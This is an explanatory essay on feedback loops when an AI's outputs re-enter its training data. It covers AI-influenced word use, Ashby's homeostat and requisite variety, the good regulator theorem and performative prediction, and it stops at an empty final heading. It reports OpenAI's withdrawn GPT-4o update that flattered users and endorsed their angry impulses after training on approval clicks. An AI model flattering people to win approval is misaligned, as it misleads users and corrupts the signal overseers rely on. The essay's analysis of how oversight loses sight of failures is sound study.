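# Feedback loops and homeostasis in societies with a dominant AI

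## How an AI's outputs return to it as training data

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns to write from a very large body of text, much of it gathered from the web. People use the chatbot to draft and polish their own writing, and they publish much of the result. When the company gathers web text again to train its next model, it also collects some of the earlier model's phrasing. The system's outputs return after a delay as its inputs, which makes this a closed loop, or feedback loop. Control engineers ask whether such a loop settles, drifts or gets stuck. The answer matters more when much of a society relies on one AI system, because a single loop then includes a great many people.

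The best-documented case is the word "delve", which early ChatGPT models favoured heavily. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) examines its use in unscripted podcast speech, because a writer can paste a chatbot's word without adopting it. The study compares "delve" with a "synthetic control", a weighted blend of other words whose use had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology episodes than the control predicted. In a separate experiment, 496 people played a picture game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms for each object. When they later described new pictures without the chatbot, they used its synonym 58% of the time and the other synonym 23% of the time.

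The influence is larger in writing. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) cites an analysis of PubMed, the database of medical papers, which implies that authors ran at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts through a language model. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable web pages held AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, a share growing by 8.1 percentage points a year. The study drew its pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists among that model's sources.

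Each of these measurements covers one link of the chain, and none follows a phrase through the whole loop. On the first link, *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025), which found a moderate rise of AI-associated words in unscripted speech, acknowledges that chatbots may have picked up and only amplified words that were already becoming more common. Yakura and colleagues tested for this by repeating their analysis with false, earlier release dates for ChatGPT, and found no comparable shift. The random assignment in their experiment rules out this explanation for individual speakers. Amplification is enough to make a loop, even if the AI did not start the change.

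### The routes back

Ratings return a chatbot's outputs to it faster than published text, which people have to write and publish before the next crawl can collect it. After a chatbot's first training on text, people usually compare pairs of its answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared a small version of Meta's Llama model before and after this stage. Its use of the word "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 times per million words. They then showed raters pairs of abstracts that differed mainly in how many of the favoured words they contained, and the raters chose the version with more of them 52.4% of the time. The two Llama versions also differ in other ways, so the experiment does not settle the cause, but it suggests how training can turn a preference too slight for any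 single rater to notice into a very large one.

Ratings also come from ordinary users. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o that flattered people and endorsed their doubts and angry impulses, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a training signal, and the combined changes had weakened the main signal "holding sycophancy in check". The company had tested the update on a small number of users beforehand, and they liked it. Such tests partly counted the same clicks, so the favorable result was unsurprising and was not an independent check on the update.

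People's behaviour also becomes training data, even though they often don't mean it as an opinion. A video service records how long people watch, but they can only watch what it has shown them. Developers also use conversations. OpenAI may train on exchanges with ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, subject to users' settings. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 includes chats that users have allowed the company to use. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) point out in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that the people developers pay to label data sometimes use an AI to do it. AI outputs can also become training data without involving the public. OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to write synthetic data (training data produced by a model) for GPT-6 Astra.

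The least visible way an AI's outputs return to it is through decisions that affect which outcomes are recorded. A hiring algorithm gets performance data only on people the firm hired, and a lender's model gets repayment data only on people who received a loan. Crime-prediction software gets data mostly from places police patrol, and it helps choose those places. The data don't show how rejected applicants would have done, so mistaken rejections are never used to correct the model.

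### Five places where a decision re-enters

In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) sorted feedback loops by the part of a decision system that the output re-enters. In their description, each person comes from a population and has a real attribute, such as the ability to repay a debt. The system has only measurable features to work with, such as a credit score. A model uses these features to make a prediction, and a rule turns the prediction into a decision. The outcome follows some time later and may be added to the data used to retrain the model, which means fitting a new version of it.

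In a sampling loop, the decision changes who uses the system. Speech recognition works worse for non-native speakers, so some of them stop using it, and the next version learns from a narrower set of voices. In an individual loop, the decision changes the person, as when a news recommender shifts its readers' opinions. In a feature loop, it changes only a measurement of the person. For example, repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score. In an outcome loop, the decision changes the event that the model was predicting, an effect researchers call performativity. A lender who expects a default charges more interest, and the higher rate makes default more likely. In a model loop, as in the hiring case above, the decision determines which examples are used in the next round of training.

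Retraining alone does not create a feedback loop. Pagan and colleagues classify a system as open-loop with memory if every case enters the dataset regardless of the system's decision and the decisions change nothing else. Some loops also arise because people adapt strategically to the system. For example, students who study for the test without learning the subject change the features the system observes but not their ability.

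The scheme was designed for yes-or-no decisions about people and fits chatbots a little awkwardly, but it distinguishes two routes into the training data that the phrase "AI text on the web" lumps together. Text that someone pastes from a chatbot enters directly, as in a model loop. A word that someone has picked up from a chatbot and now uses unaided enters because the chatbot has changed how that person writes, as in an individual loop. A developer with a good enough detector could filter out the pasted text, but no detector can remove the second kind, because a person wrote it. Yakura and colleagues conclude that human language can no longer serve as an independent anchor for training. This matters for model collapse, the loss of rare content and then of quality in models trained repeatedly on synthetic data, because fresh human writing was supposed to help protect against it.

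### A loop in one line

Much of what these loops do depends on one number. Let x be something measurable about the AI's output, say how often it writes "delve" per million words. In the simplest case the next version's value is

x(next) = s + g·x

The term s is the outside signal, the information entering the loop that the AI did not shape. The gain, g, is how much of a change in the AI's output comes back in the next round. If the chatbot's rate rises by ten and this alone raises its successor's by three, g is 0.3. A fixed point is a state that another round leaves unchanged. Setting x(next) equal to x gives a fixed point of s/(1 − g), unless g is one. Each round multiplies any distance from that point by g, and the point is stable if the distance shrinks.

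| Gain | A small disturbance | Over many rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | shrinks each round | x settles |
| Exactly 1 | stays, and later ones add to it | x wanders |
| Above 1 | grows each round | x runs away |
| Between −1 and 0 | shrinks, changing sides each round | x settles after overshooting |
| Below −1 | grows, changing sides each round | x swings ever wider |

A feedback loop can stabilize at a bad value. It settles at x = s/(1 − g), where s is the outside signal and g is the gain, so as g approaches one, a small error in s becomes a large error in x.

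The loop's gain depends on how much people pick up from the AI as well as on how much AI text is in the data, so the 24% of web pages does not translate directly into a gain of 0.24. Suppose that the model copies its data faithfully, that a share a of the data is pasted AI text, and that people writing unaided use the word at a rate h + b·x, where h is their old habit, x is the AI's rate, and b is their uptake from the AI. The gain is then a + (1 − a)·b, which is more than a whenever people pick up anything from the AI. The resting value is h/(1 − b), which does not depend on a. On these assumptions, pasted text slows the loop's return to its resting value, but only the habits that people absorb change that value. Real training also does not copy its data faithfully. If the ratings stage raised "nuanced" from 0.6 to 51.4, it multiplied a preference many times over before the text reached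 the web.

### When growth has a limit

Runaway growth eventually stops, because a word can fill only so much of a text and a market share can't exceed 100%. The gain falls near such a limit because a further push can change little. Suppose the gain is below one when x is low, above one in the middle range, and below one again near the top. The loop can then have three fixed points. The lowest and highest are stable and the middle one is unstable, so the system falls towards the lowest if it starts slightly below the middle point and rises towards the highest if it starts slightly above. Two societies with the same AI and the same outside signal could end up in different states because they started in different places.

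Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform that recommends a single item to 1,000 users. Each recommendation raised a user's interest in the item, and each omission lowered it. Users who started above the midpoint mostly drifted towards strong interest and the rest towards none, and they stayed there.

Whether a feedback loop is positive or negative doesn't determine whether it is stable. In systems theory, a positive loop amplifies a change and a negative loop opposes it, though elsewhere "negative" often just means harmful. Pagan and colleagues write that positive feedback guarantees instability only in linear systems, those without ceilings or thresholds, but it doesn't guarantee instability even there. The one-line loop is linear, and with a gain of one half it amplifies every change in s but still settles. Negative feedback can be unstable if a correction is so strong or so late that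 it overshoots, and the next correction overshoots further.

All of the team's simulated loops stabilized, but not always in a good state. The feature loop removed a measurement error that had put one group at a disadvantage. The sampling loop started with two groups of about equal size, but the less interested one shrank from 504 users to 89, and this state persisted. These are toy models with parameters that the team chose, so they show what can happen but not how often.

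Homeostasis is the desirable kind of stability, in which feedback opposes deviations and keeps chosen variables within limits despite disturbances. A thermostat does this around a set point, the value that the feedback restores. The word "delve" is a rough example of such a correction in society. Its use in podcasts peaked around mid-2024, then fell to 15% below the control in science and technology and 30% below in business. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid a word known as a mark of AI writing, and OpenAI's later models used it less. But the use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained elevated. Correction requires someone to notice the deviation, and in the experiment only 15 of the 496 participants noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

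Drift is the cumulative movement that results when nobody notices a change and nothing in the loop corrects it. Lock-in is a state that the system keeps restoring, or can no longer leave, although it could once have reached others. The upper state in the three-point example would qualify, since the system returns to it after a small push. Lock-in looks the same as homeostasis mathematically, but the two differ in whether anyone chose the state and could still choose another.

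### How closed, and how dominant

In control theory, any loop with feedback is "closed". A fully closed society would have to meet a stricter condition, that no outside signal enters at all. No such society exists, because people still observe the world and some of what they record is not influenced by an AI. OpenAI hires experienced professionals to create examples of real work, and Anthropic buys physical texts. Closure is therefore a matter of degree, and outsiders cannot yet measure it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that European rules require developers to disclose broad types of training data, but neither company's summary gives the share of text that came from an AI.

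Dominance, the degree to which one AI system or several near-identical ones cause the data and behaviour in their field, also varies. For about 18 months after ChatGPT's release, a single model, GPT-3.5, dominated the consumer market, which is partly why "delve" could be traced. Use has since spread over more models and providers. This lowers dominance only to the extent that the models differ, and OpenAI reports using third-party models as well as its own to generate synthetic data. A system's influence also depends on its position in the network. In a small simulation by Yakura and colleagues, where speakers copy their neighbours' words, one well-connected speaker who never changed shifted the whole population far more than an unchanging speaker placed at random. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users is similarly well connected.

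Conceptual arguments and mathematical models establish what follows from stated assumptions. Training experiments show what happens to particular models under controlled conditions. Experiments with people can isolate a cause, but only over short periods. Observation of deployed systems captures the real feedback loop, but with many causes mixed together. Arguments about the long run go beyond anything yet measured.

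## What cybernetics says about systems that keep themselves stable

The mathematician Norbert Wiener named cybernetics in *Cybernetics* (1948) and defined it as the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Early cyberneticists wanted results that would hold for a thermostat, a brain and an economy alike. Their work consists mostly of argument, along with one famous machine, and is a natural place to look for what must be true of any loop that stays stable.

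### The homeostat

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist, built a machine called the homeostat in the 1940s and described it in *Design for a Brain* (1952). He wanted to explain how animals learn behaviour that their genes do not specify. A kitten's first reactions to a fire are unpredictable, but it soon learns to sit where the fire warms it without burning it. Ashby defined adaptation in terms of stability. An animal has essential variables, such as body temperature, that must stay within limits for it to survive, and its behaviour is adapted if it keeps them there.

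The homeostat has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top that can turn to either side of a central position. Each unit sends the other three a current roughly proportional to its magnet's deviation, and this current pushes on their magnets, so all four magnets affect one another. Each connection has a direction and a strength. With some combinations of these settings, the magnets return to the centre after a nudge, while with others each movement causes a larger one until the magnets swing away.

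Ashby supplemented this ordinary feedback by giving each unit a stepping switch with 25 positions. Each position sets the unit's incoming connections to values he took from a table of random numbers. When a magnet swings about 45° from the centre, its switch moves to a new position every two or three seconds until the magnet comes back. The four switches offer 390,625 combinations, and the machine contains no information about which of them are stable, so it keeps switching until it reaches one that holds every magnet within the limit.

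In one test, Ashby set up a single unit that fed back into itself and reversed the connection by hand, which made it unstable. The magnet ran past its limit, and the switch stepped to a new setting, which happened to work. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before a fourth worked. He compared this with an aircraft's autopilot. If someone connects an ordinary autopilot to the ailerons backwards, it makes every roll worse and keeps doing so. A homeostat in its place would start changing its own wiring once the roll became large, and would stop when it found a setting that returned the plane to level.

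Ashby called a system's ability to change its own feedback ultrastability. In the loop x(next) = s + g·x, ordinary feedback works with a fixed gain g. An ultrastable system draws a new g at random whenever x leaves its limits. Di Paolo (2006) describes such a system as a regulator for one type of disturbance that can reorganise itself in response to another.

The arrangement Ashby's machine settles on can depend on accidents. Ashby joined two of the magnets with a glass fibre so that they could only move together. The machine became unstable, searched, and found settings that worked. When he removed the fibre, it became unstable again because the new settings depended on the constraint. The machine also doesn't keep its old solutions, so if it adapts to one environment and then to a second, it has to search again when it returns to the first. By analogy, schools or newsrooms that reorganise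 around an AI may work well with it and badly without it, even though they managed before it came.

Ashby also found something like a remedy, which was to reverse one connection from time to time. The machine then rejected settings that were stable with the connection in only one direction and kept the first that was stable in both. An institution that regularly did part of its work without its AI would be under similar pressure to find arrangements that work both with and without it.

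### The cost of joining everything

Ultrastability guarantees that a system will keep a stable arrangement once it finds one, but not that it will find one soon. To illustrate this, Ashby supposes that any given setting has a one in ten chance of being stable in a particular environment, that these chances are independent, and that finding a stable setting for one environment takes a second on average. If one setting has to suit N environments, the chance of success at each trial is 1 in 10^N, and the average search takes 10^N/10 seconds. That is 100 seconds for three environments and 3.2 billion centuries for twenty. He also concluded that a homeostat with as many parts as a brain would, for practical purposes, have no chance of finding a stable state.

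A system can avoid a long search by letting its parts settle separately. Suppose each of the twenty environments has its own part of the system, and a part that succeeds keeps its setting while the others keep searching. On the same assumptions, the whole job takes about 20 seconds if the parts search one after another, and under four if they all search at once. (These two figures are simple arithmetic, not Ashby's own.) In *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, Battle put a simulated homeostat into a simulated robot and likewise found that adding units lengthened the search.

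In Ashby's account, a large system needs parts that are independent some of the time, but not completely separate. For example, a learner driver who swerves towards the pavement whenever he changes gear needs to make his steering independent of his gear changes, but he still has to coordinate his eyes and hands.

A dominant AI makes institutions less independent of one another. Courts, clinics, schools and newspapers used to have their own habits and their own ways of noticing failure, and one could change without disturbing the rest. If they all rely on the same model, an update that solves the clinics' problem may also change the answers the courts get. Fewer settings suit all of them, and a bad setting affects everyone who uses the model, as happened when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter its users.

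The argument seems right in direction, but Ashby's numbers would greatly exaggerate the effect. He assumed a blind search in which each trial succeeds or fails completely, whereas developers test a model before release and have some idea which changes will help. A language model can also respond differently to a doctor and a lawyer, which gives it some of the internal independence that Ashby wanted. And a good correction to a shared model reaches every user at once. How much harm joining does therefore depends on how often a change made for one field affects another. The same question arises when modellers compare local aggregators, which are AIs that learn from a population's beliefs and report a summary back, with a global one.

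### Variety

A fixed set of responses limits what a regulator can achieve, even with unlimited time. Ashby (1956) worked out this limit in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* using a game. A disturbance occurs, the regulator sees it and chooses a response, and a table gives the outcome. Here is an example with eight disturbances and two responses, with letters for the outcomes.

| Disturbance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
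|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First response | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h |
| Second response | b | a | d | c | f | e | h | g |

Suppose a regulator has two possible responses to eight disturbances, and its goal is to produce the same outcome every time. Each response leads to a different outcome for every disturbance, so it can produce a particular outcome for only one disturbance, and two responses can produce that outcome for at most two. Eight disturbances therefore leave at least 8/2 = 4 outcomes. The regulator can reach this minimum by getting *a* from disturbances 1 and 2, *c* from 3 and 4, *e* from 5 and 6, and *g* from 7 and 8. With r disturbances and c responses, the minimum is r/c, so for a given number of disturbances, only more responses can lower it. This is the law of requisite variety, where variety means the number of distinguishable states.

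Having many responses is not enough, because they also have to fit the disturbances. Ashby proved a second version of the law using entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Under a similar condition on the table, and in modern notation, it reads

H(outcome) ≥ H(disturbance) − I(response; disturbance)

The last term is the information that the response carries about the disturbance. Eight equally likely disturbances have an entropy of 3 bits, and a choice between two responses can carry at most 1 bit, so at least 2 bits remain, equivalent to four equally likely outcomes. A regulator that chose among a hundred responses at random would remove none of the entropy. In one of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten divisions, each of which can vary its manoeuvres by a million bits a day. His ten signallers can together send him only 576,000 bits a day, so he can't counter everything the enemy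 does, however skilful he is.

Suppose a review body can distinguish eight kinds of failure in an AI's answers and has a suitable response to each. At best, it can hold the outcome constant. Then its staff start using the same AI to summarise complaints and draft findings, and the summaries merge the eight kinds of failure into two. The rule book still lists eight responses, but in practice the staff choose between two, and at least four outcomes get through, even though the body's budget and powers haven't changed. A second reviewer adds little if both read the same summaries. An AI could also improve oversight by helping a small staff read complaints they would otherwise never open. We can't predict from Ashby's law of requisite variety which will happen, but we can use it to work out how much control overseers could lose if they come to see only the distinctions that the AI draws for them.

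The limit is also looser when several disturbances have the same effect under the same response, because fewer responses are then needed. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium that finds food and avoids poisons with only two actions, making more random movements or fewer. *Ashby's law of requisite variety* (Berrisford, 2019) describes applying the law to whole institutions or nations as arguably more art than science. There is no agreed way to count a society's disturbances. Ashby did apply the law to a nation, claiming that Hitler's power to regulate Germany amounted to that of exactly one man, though he added that the future would have to test the statement.

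### What good regulation hides

The regulator in Ashby's game gets information about each disturbance before it affects the outcome, but many real regulators can respond only to the errors that disturbances cause. A thermostat controlling a water bath, for example, can't respond to a cold flask until the flask is in the water and the temperature has begun to fall. Ashby showed that this kind of regulator can never be perfect, because the steadier it holds the temperature, the less information it gets about disturbances, so it has to allow small errors in order to prevent large ones.

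Successful regulation also hides disturbances from other people. Someone in a well air-conditioned room with the blinds drawn can't tell what the weather is like, and the family of a skilled provider may go through hard times without noticing. An AI that helps people cope with a failing public service, for example by drafting appeals and finding workarounds, could keep them fairly comfortable while the service gets worse. This would regulate their comfort well, but it would also weaken the complaints that might have led someone to repair the service.

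### Must a regulator contain a model?

If a regulator's responses have to fit the disturbances, it seemingly must somehow represent the system it regulates. In 1970 Conant and Ashby published a theorem to this effect in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They hoped neurophysiologists could learn from it what a brain has to do to keep the organism alive.

In this set-up, the system's state and the regulator's response together determine an outcome, and the best regulators make the outcome as predictable as possible. The theorem states that the simplest of these best regulators always give the same response to the same state. If a regulator sometimes gave two responses to the same state that led to different outcomes, shifting probability towards whichever outcome was already at least as common overall would make the outcome more predictable, so that regulator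 couldn't be one of the best. All of a best regulator's responses to a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. Choosing randomly among them adds complexity without making the outcome more predictable, so the simplest best regulators use only one response for each state.

The result is sound, but it proves much less than the paper's title suggests. "Model" means only that the response is a function of the state. A regulator that does the same thing in every state can qualify, if that happens to keep the outcome constant. The regulator also sees the state directly, so it doesn't need to infer or remember anything, and those are the main reasons people want a model. "Good" means predictable, so a regulator that reliably produced a disaster would count as good.

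John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a repair to the theorem in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). His regulator receives incomplete data about the system and must store information from it before learning which of many possible goals it must serve. If the range of goals is wide enough, the stored information must preserve the whole probability distribution over the system's states given the data. The smallest sufficient store contains only that distribution, which is far closer to the ordinary idea of a model.

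The repair depends on the variety of goals, which I think is the useful part for thinking about oversight. An agency that checks one number each year may need very little understanding of an AI, but one that must answer unforeseen questions needs a real model of it. If most of the agency's data come from the AI or its developer, that model can be no better than the data they supply.

### Speed

A regulator that understands the system can still be too slow. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a 1960 article in *Science*, Wiener disputed the belief that a machine can do only what its makers understand and control. Programs that learned to play checkers could already beat the people who wrote them. Wiener also argued that a machine may act so fast that people cannot gather the information they need to intervene before the action is complete, much as a driver may see a wall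 too late to brake. If people can't interfere once the machine has started, he argued, they had better be sure beforehand that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

The homeostat offers no protection in this situation. It detects a bad setting only by crossing a limit, so it has to survive the crossing to correct itself. Ashby pointed out that it would not avoid a state that released a powerful spring and dragged its magnets away. Traps work on animals for the same reason. Trial and error can deal with an AI's mistakes if they are gradual and reversible, but Wiener warned about mistakes that are sudden and irreversible.

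Reorganising too fast is also dangerous. In a journal entry of July 1941 (online at ashby.info), Ashby noted that a higher level of a system must usually change more slowly than a lower one, so that the lower level has time to settle. The homeostat needed its pause of two or three seconds for this reason. With a shorter pause, it could discard a good setting before the magnets had returned, and with a much longer one, a bad setting could do serious damage. If a developer retrains a model before people have adjusted to the last version, the new data describe behaviour that is still changing. A society may therefore want to stop a harmful output within minutes but wait months between changes to the model that everyone relies on.

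### The observer in the loop

Nobody can stand outside a society and nudge it as Ashby did with his machine. Cybernetics itself ran into this problem in the late 1960s, as the media theorist Anna-Verena Nosthoff recounts in a 2026 interview with the Institute of Network Cultures. The anthropologist Margaret Mead urged cyberneticians to apply their ideas to their own organisations, and Heinz von Foerster, who edited her text, called the result second-order cybernetics. He thought that earlier work, including Ashby's homeostat, could not account for the person describing the system. According to Nosthoff, the philosopher Hans Jonas had made a similar objection in 1953.

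Wiener wrote that a study of the stock market is likely to upset the stock market, and that social scientists can't be sure they haven't created a good part of what they observe. The same difficulty affects research on AI. Johnson (2026) argues in *Measuring the Machine* that benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, help shape what the models appear to be. She writes that models, people and institutions jointly produce values in what she calls Machine–Society–Human Loops. A researcher who uses a chatbot to sort survey answers about chatbots is part of such a loop.

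This makes measurement harder but not impossible. Yakura and colleagues isolated an effect with a randomised experiment, even though they too lived in a world full of AI text. Nosthoff objects to second-order cybernetics for a different reason. She argues that it starts from the system and returns to the system, and so leaves no room for anyone who stands outside the system and has a claim on it.

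### Stable at what value?

A regulating loop restores its set point whether the set point is good or bad, although the word "homeostasis" comes from physiology and sounds like a description of health. Throughout his book, Ashby assumed that outside considerations had already fixed the goal, as one room may have to be hot for incubation and another cold for refrigeration. He also showed that a perfect regulator gives complete control to whoever chooses the target, since a regulator that can hold the outcome at *a* despite every disturbance may be able to hold it equally well at *b* or *c*. A government may use the same mechanism to keep hunger or dissent within limits.

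Homeostasis sounds desirable because of its history in biology. Human body temperature is a reasonable thing to defend because natural selection has eliminated organisms that defended worse values. Even there, Ashby noted, what survives over the ages is a pattern of genes and not the individual. The targets in an AI's training have not been tested in a comparable way. They are often stand-ins for something harder to measure, and a system with badly placed limits can pursue the wrong goal or fail to act when it is in danger. Ashby's example was a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain. Several times, her mother smelt burning flesh and found her leaning calmly against the hot stove. Users' approval is a similarly unreliable warning signal for an AI that flatters them.

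Almost any good life requires a few variables, such as the food supply, to stay stable. But stability also protects a bad arrangement from the people trying to change it, which is why permanent lock-in is a separate worry from collapse.

Stafford Beer, a British management theorist, treated the choice of goals as a separate function. His viable system model, in *Brain of the Firm* (1972), divides any organisation that can survive independently into five functions. System One does the work, System Two stops the working units from disrupting one another, and System Three manages them from day to day. System Four monitors the outside world and looks ahead. System Five sets the organisation's purpose and settles conflicts between present and future demands. Beer tried to apply the model in Chile in the early 1970s, in a project called Cybersyn. When he drew the model for President Salvador Allende,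 he intended to say that System Five represented the president, but Allende said it represented the people.

A dominant AI could enter this scheme as a System Four, a source of information about the world. A problem arises if the people in System Five also consult it when forming their goals, because the loop then changes its own set point. A thermostat whose target followed the room's temperature would never register an error, however cold the room became.

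Beer also held that the purpose of a system is what it does. This maxim is useful for finding a set point. If a company's retraining restores users' time on the app after every dip, the loop regulates time on the app, whatever goal the company states. Nosthoff objects that a view centred on whether a system operates and reproduces itself loses sight of purpose and is easy to exploit politically, though she grants that Beer mostly kept the political purpose in view in Chile. Identifying the value a loop maintains also gives no reason to accept that value.

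A more basic objection is that a society has no agreed set point. A body keeps its temperature near one value, but citizens disagree about taxes, religion and what counts as harm. Calling a society's present state its equilibrium can therefore make one side's victory look like what everyone wanted. According to Nosthoff, the German social theorists Jürgen Habermas and Wolf-Dieter Narr complained that the language of systems was too detached from political questions of inequality, participation and resistance.

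Regulation requires acceptable limits rather than a single target. Ashby defined survival as staying within a set of acceptable states, and his targets could include several conditions at once. People who disagree about the ideal distribution of income may still agree that nobody should starve. This approach works for a few extremes, but people disagree again once someone has to decide where the limit lies and who pays for keeping to it.

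Another answer is to protect the means of changing course, such as elections, a free press and the power to withdraw an AI, and leave the goals open to debate. Allende's reading of the fifth box fits this answer. It is more promising because it doesn't require agreement on outcomes. But it works only if people's judgements come partly from outside the system they are judging. Otherwise the procedures will still function, but people will use them only to approve what the AI has already led them to want.

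Wiener doubted that large modern societies were homeostatic. He thought small, close-knit communities regulated themselves fairly well because their members knew one another and had a common stock of information. In large societies, he wrote, control of the means of communication, such as newspapers, radio and film, was the most important force against homeostasis. A chatbot that drafts and summarises much of what people read is also a means of communication in this sense.

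## The mathematics of repeated retraining

Wiener's remark that studying the stock market can upset it restates an old worry in economics. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that statistics could never make economic forecasts reliable, because an authoritative forecast changes what people do and therefore the outcome. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, replied that a public forecast can still come true.

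Suppose some voters favour the underdog, so a candidate whose forecast share is y actually gets 0.8 − 0.5y. A forecast of 60% produces a result of 50%, and a forecast of 50% produces 55%, but a forecast of 53.3% comes true. Simon's argument shows that such a forecast exists whenever the result depends continuously on the forecast. In a square with forecasts along the bottom and results up the side, the curve of results runs unbroken from the left edge to the right edge, so it has to meet the diagonal, where forecast and result are equal.

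This proves that a self-fulfilling forecast exists, but it doesn't give the pollster a way to find it. The obvious method is to publish each result as the next forecast, which is a simple form of retraining. In this example the gain is −0.5, so the forecasts overshoot a little and then settle.

### Stable models and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) brought the problem into machine learning. It replaced the pollster's single number with a model that makes predictions about many people, and the curve of results with a distribution map, which gives the distribution of data that people would generate under each possible model. A strict lending model, for example, would lead to one mixture of incomes, credit lines and defaults, and a lenient one to another. The map depends only on the model currently in use, so the same model always leads to the same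 distribution of data.

A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average error on the data that this model brings about. Retraining on those data returns the same model, so a stable model is a fixed point of retraining. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower average error when each is measured on the data it would itself bring about.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal models with coins whose bias depends partly on the prediction. Suppose that if the model predicted 50% for every coin, red coins would land heads 70% of the time and blue coins 30%. Moving a prediction away from 50% moves the true rate a fifth as far in the same direction. The stable model predicts 75% for red coins, and 75% of them land heads. The optimal model predicts 83%, but only 77% land heads. Its predictions are further from the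 true rate, but its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because the exaggerated predictions make the coins more lopsided and therefore easier to guess.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this second way of reducing error steering, as opposed to learning. A developer can check whether a model is stable by collecting current data, fitting a new model to them and seeing whether the new model does better. Checking whether a model is optimal is harder, because current data don't show how people would behave under a model that nobody has released. The survey compares stable points to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

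### When people respond weakly

In their main theorem, Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. The sensitivity, ε, limits how strongly the data respond to the model. If two models' parameters differ by a distance d, the distributions they produce differ by at most εd in earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to reshape one heap of data into the other. The other two symbols describe the loss function, which scores the model's errors. The loss has zero slope at the best model for a given dataset, and γ is the least amount by which the slope grows with each unit of distance from that model. β is the most the slope can change when a data point moves by one unit.

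Suppose two models are a distance d apart, and each is retrained on the data it brings about. Those data differ by at most εd, so the slope of the loss at any given point differs by at most βεd. Since the slope grows by at least γ per unit of distance, this difference can move the best model by at most βεd/γ. Each round therefore multiplies the distance between the two models by at most εβ/γ, which acts as the gain, g. If this is below one, retraining converges to the same model from every starting point. For a model that predicts an average using squared error, β equals γ, so the condition is that the average moves by less than the prediction does.

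The theorem can fail if any of its assumptions is false. Suppose that an outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is above one half, and 1 otherwise. No forecast is then stable, and retraining makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Jumps like this happen in practice. Schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and researchers in Wisconsin found a jump in graduation rates at that cutoff. Convergence can also fail if the loss is a straight line instead of a curve, no matter how weakly people respond to the forecast.

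When people respond weakly to a model, the stable and optimal models are also close together, so steering people's behavior brings little improvement. A weak response cannot be assumed when one AI is dominant.

### A weak signal and a strong AI

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what happens when a model influences its data more than anything else does. His example is a video service that predicts how long people will watch each video and shows those with high predictions more prominently. Watch time then depends partly on a video's quality, which the model can't change, and partly on the prediction. If the prediction is x, the average watch time is s + g·x, where s is the outside signal from quality and g is the gain.

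A model fitted by squared error predicts the average of its data, so the next prediction is s + g·x, the one-line loop from the first section. Hardt adds a penalty, δ, on large predictions. The model now chooses the value a that minimises (a − m)² + δa², where m is the average watch time. Setting the slope to zero gives a = m/(1 + δ), so the loop becomes

x(next) = (s + g·x)/(1 + δ)

It has a fixed point at s/(1 + δ − g), and each round multiplies the distance from that point by g/(1 + δ). Machine learning normally uses such penalties to stop a model from fitting noise, but here the penalty reduces the gain. The table shows the results for a signal of 0.1.

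| Gain | Penalty | Distance multiplied each round by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | none | 0.9 | settles at 1, and the error halves in about 6.6 rounds |
| 1.1 | none | 1.1 | runs away, reaching about 116 after 50 rounds from zero |
| 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.73 | settles at 0.25 |
| −1.2 | none | −1.2 | swings ever wider around 0.045 |
| −1.2 | 0.5 | −0.8 | overshoots, then settles at 0.037 |

Traffic predictions typically have a negative gain, because drivers crowd onto whichever road the service recommends. Starting from zero with a gain of −1.2 and no penalty, the successive predictions are 0.1, −0.02, 0.124, −0.049 and 0.159.

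The penalty biases the model's predictions. In the third row the model keeps predicting 0.25, while people actually watch 0.1 + 1.1 × 0.25 = 0.375. Retraining never removes this error, because the penalty produces it again each time. Without the penalty, the only prediction that would come true is −1, which makes no sense for watch time. A developer who can't accept a biased prediction therefore can't use the penalty to solve the problem.

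Hardt also shows how a developer could measure the gain before the loop settles. Starting from zero, the first two rounds of the loop in the third row produce 0.067 and 0.116. The second change is 0.73 times the first, and multiplying that ratio by 1 + δ gives the gain, 1.1. The update rule then gives the signal. Three successive versions of a model are enough, provided that the signal and the gain stay the same between them.

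### Why only the ranking survives

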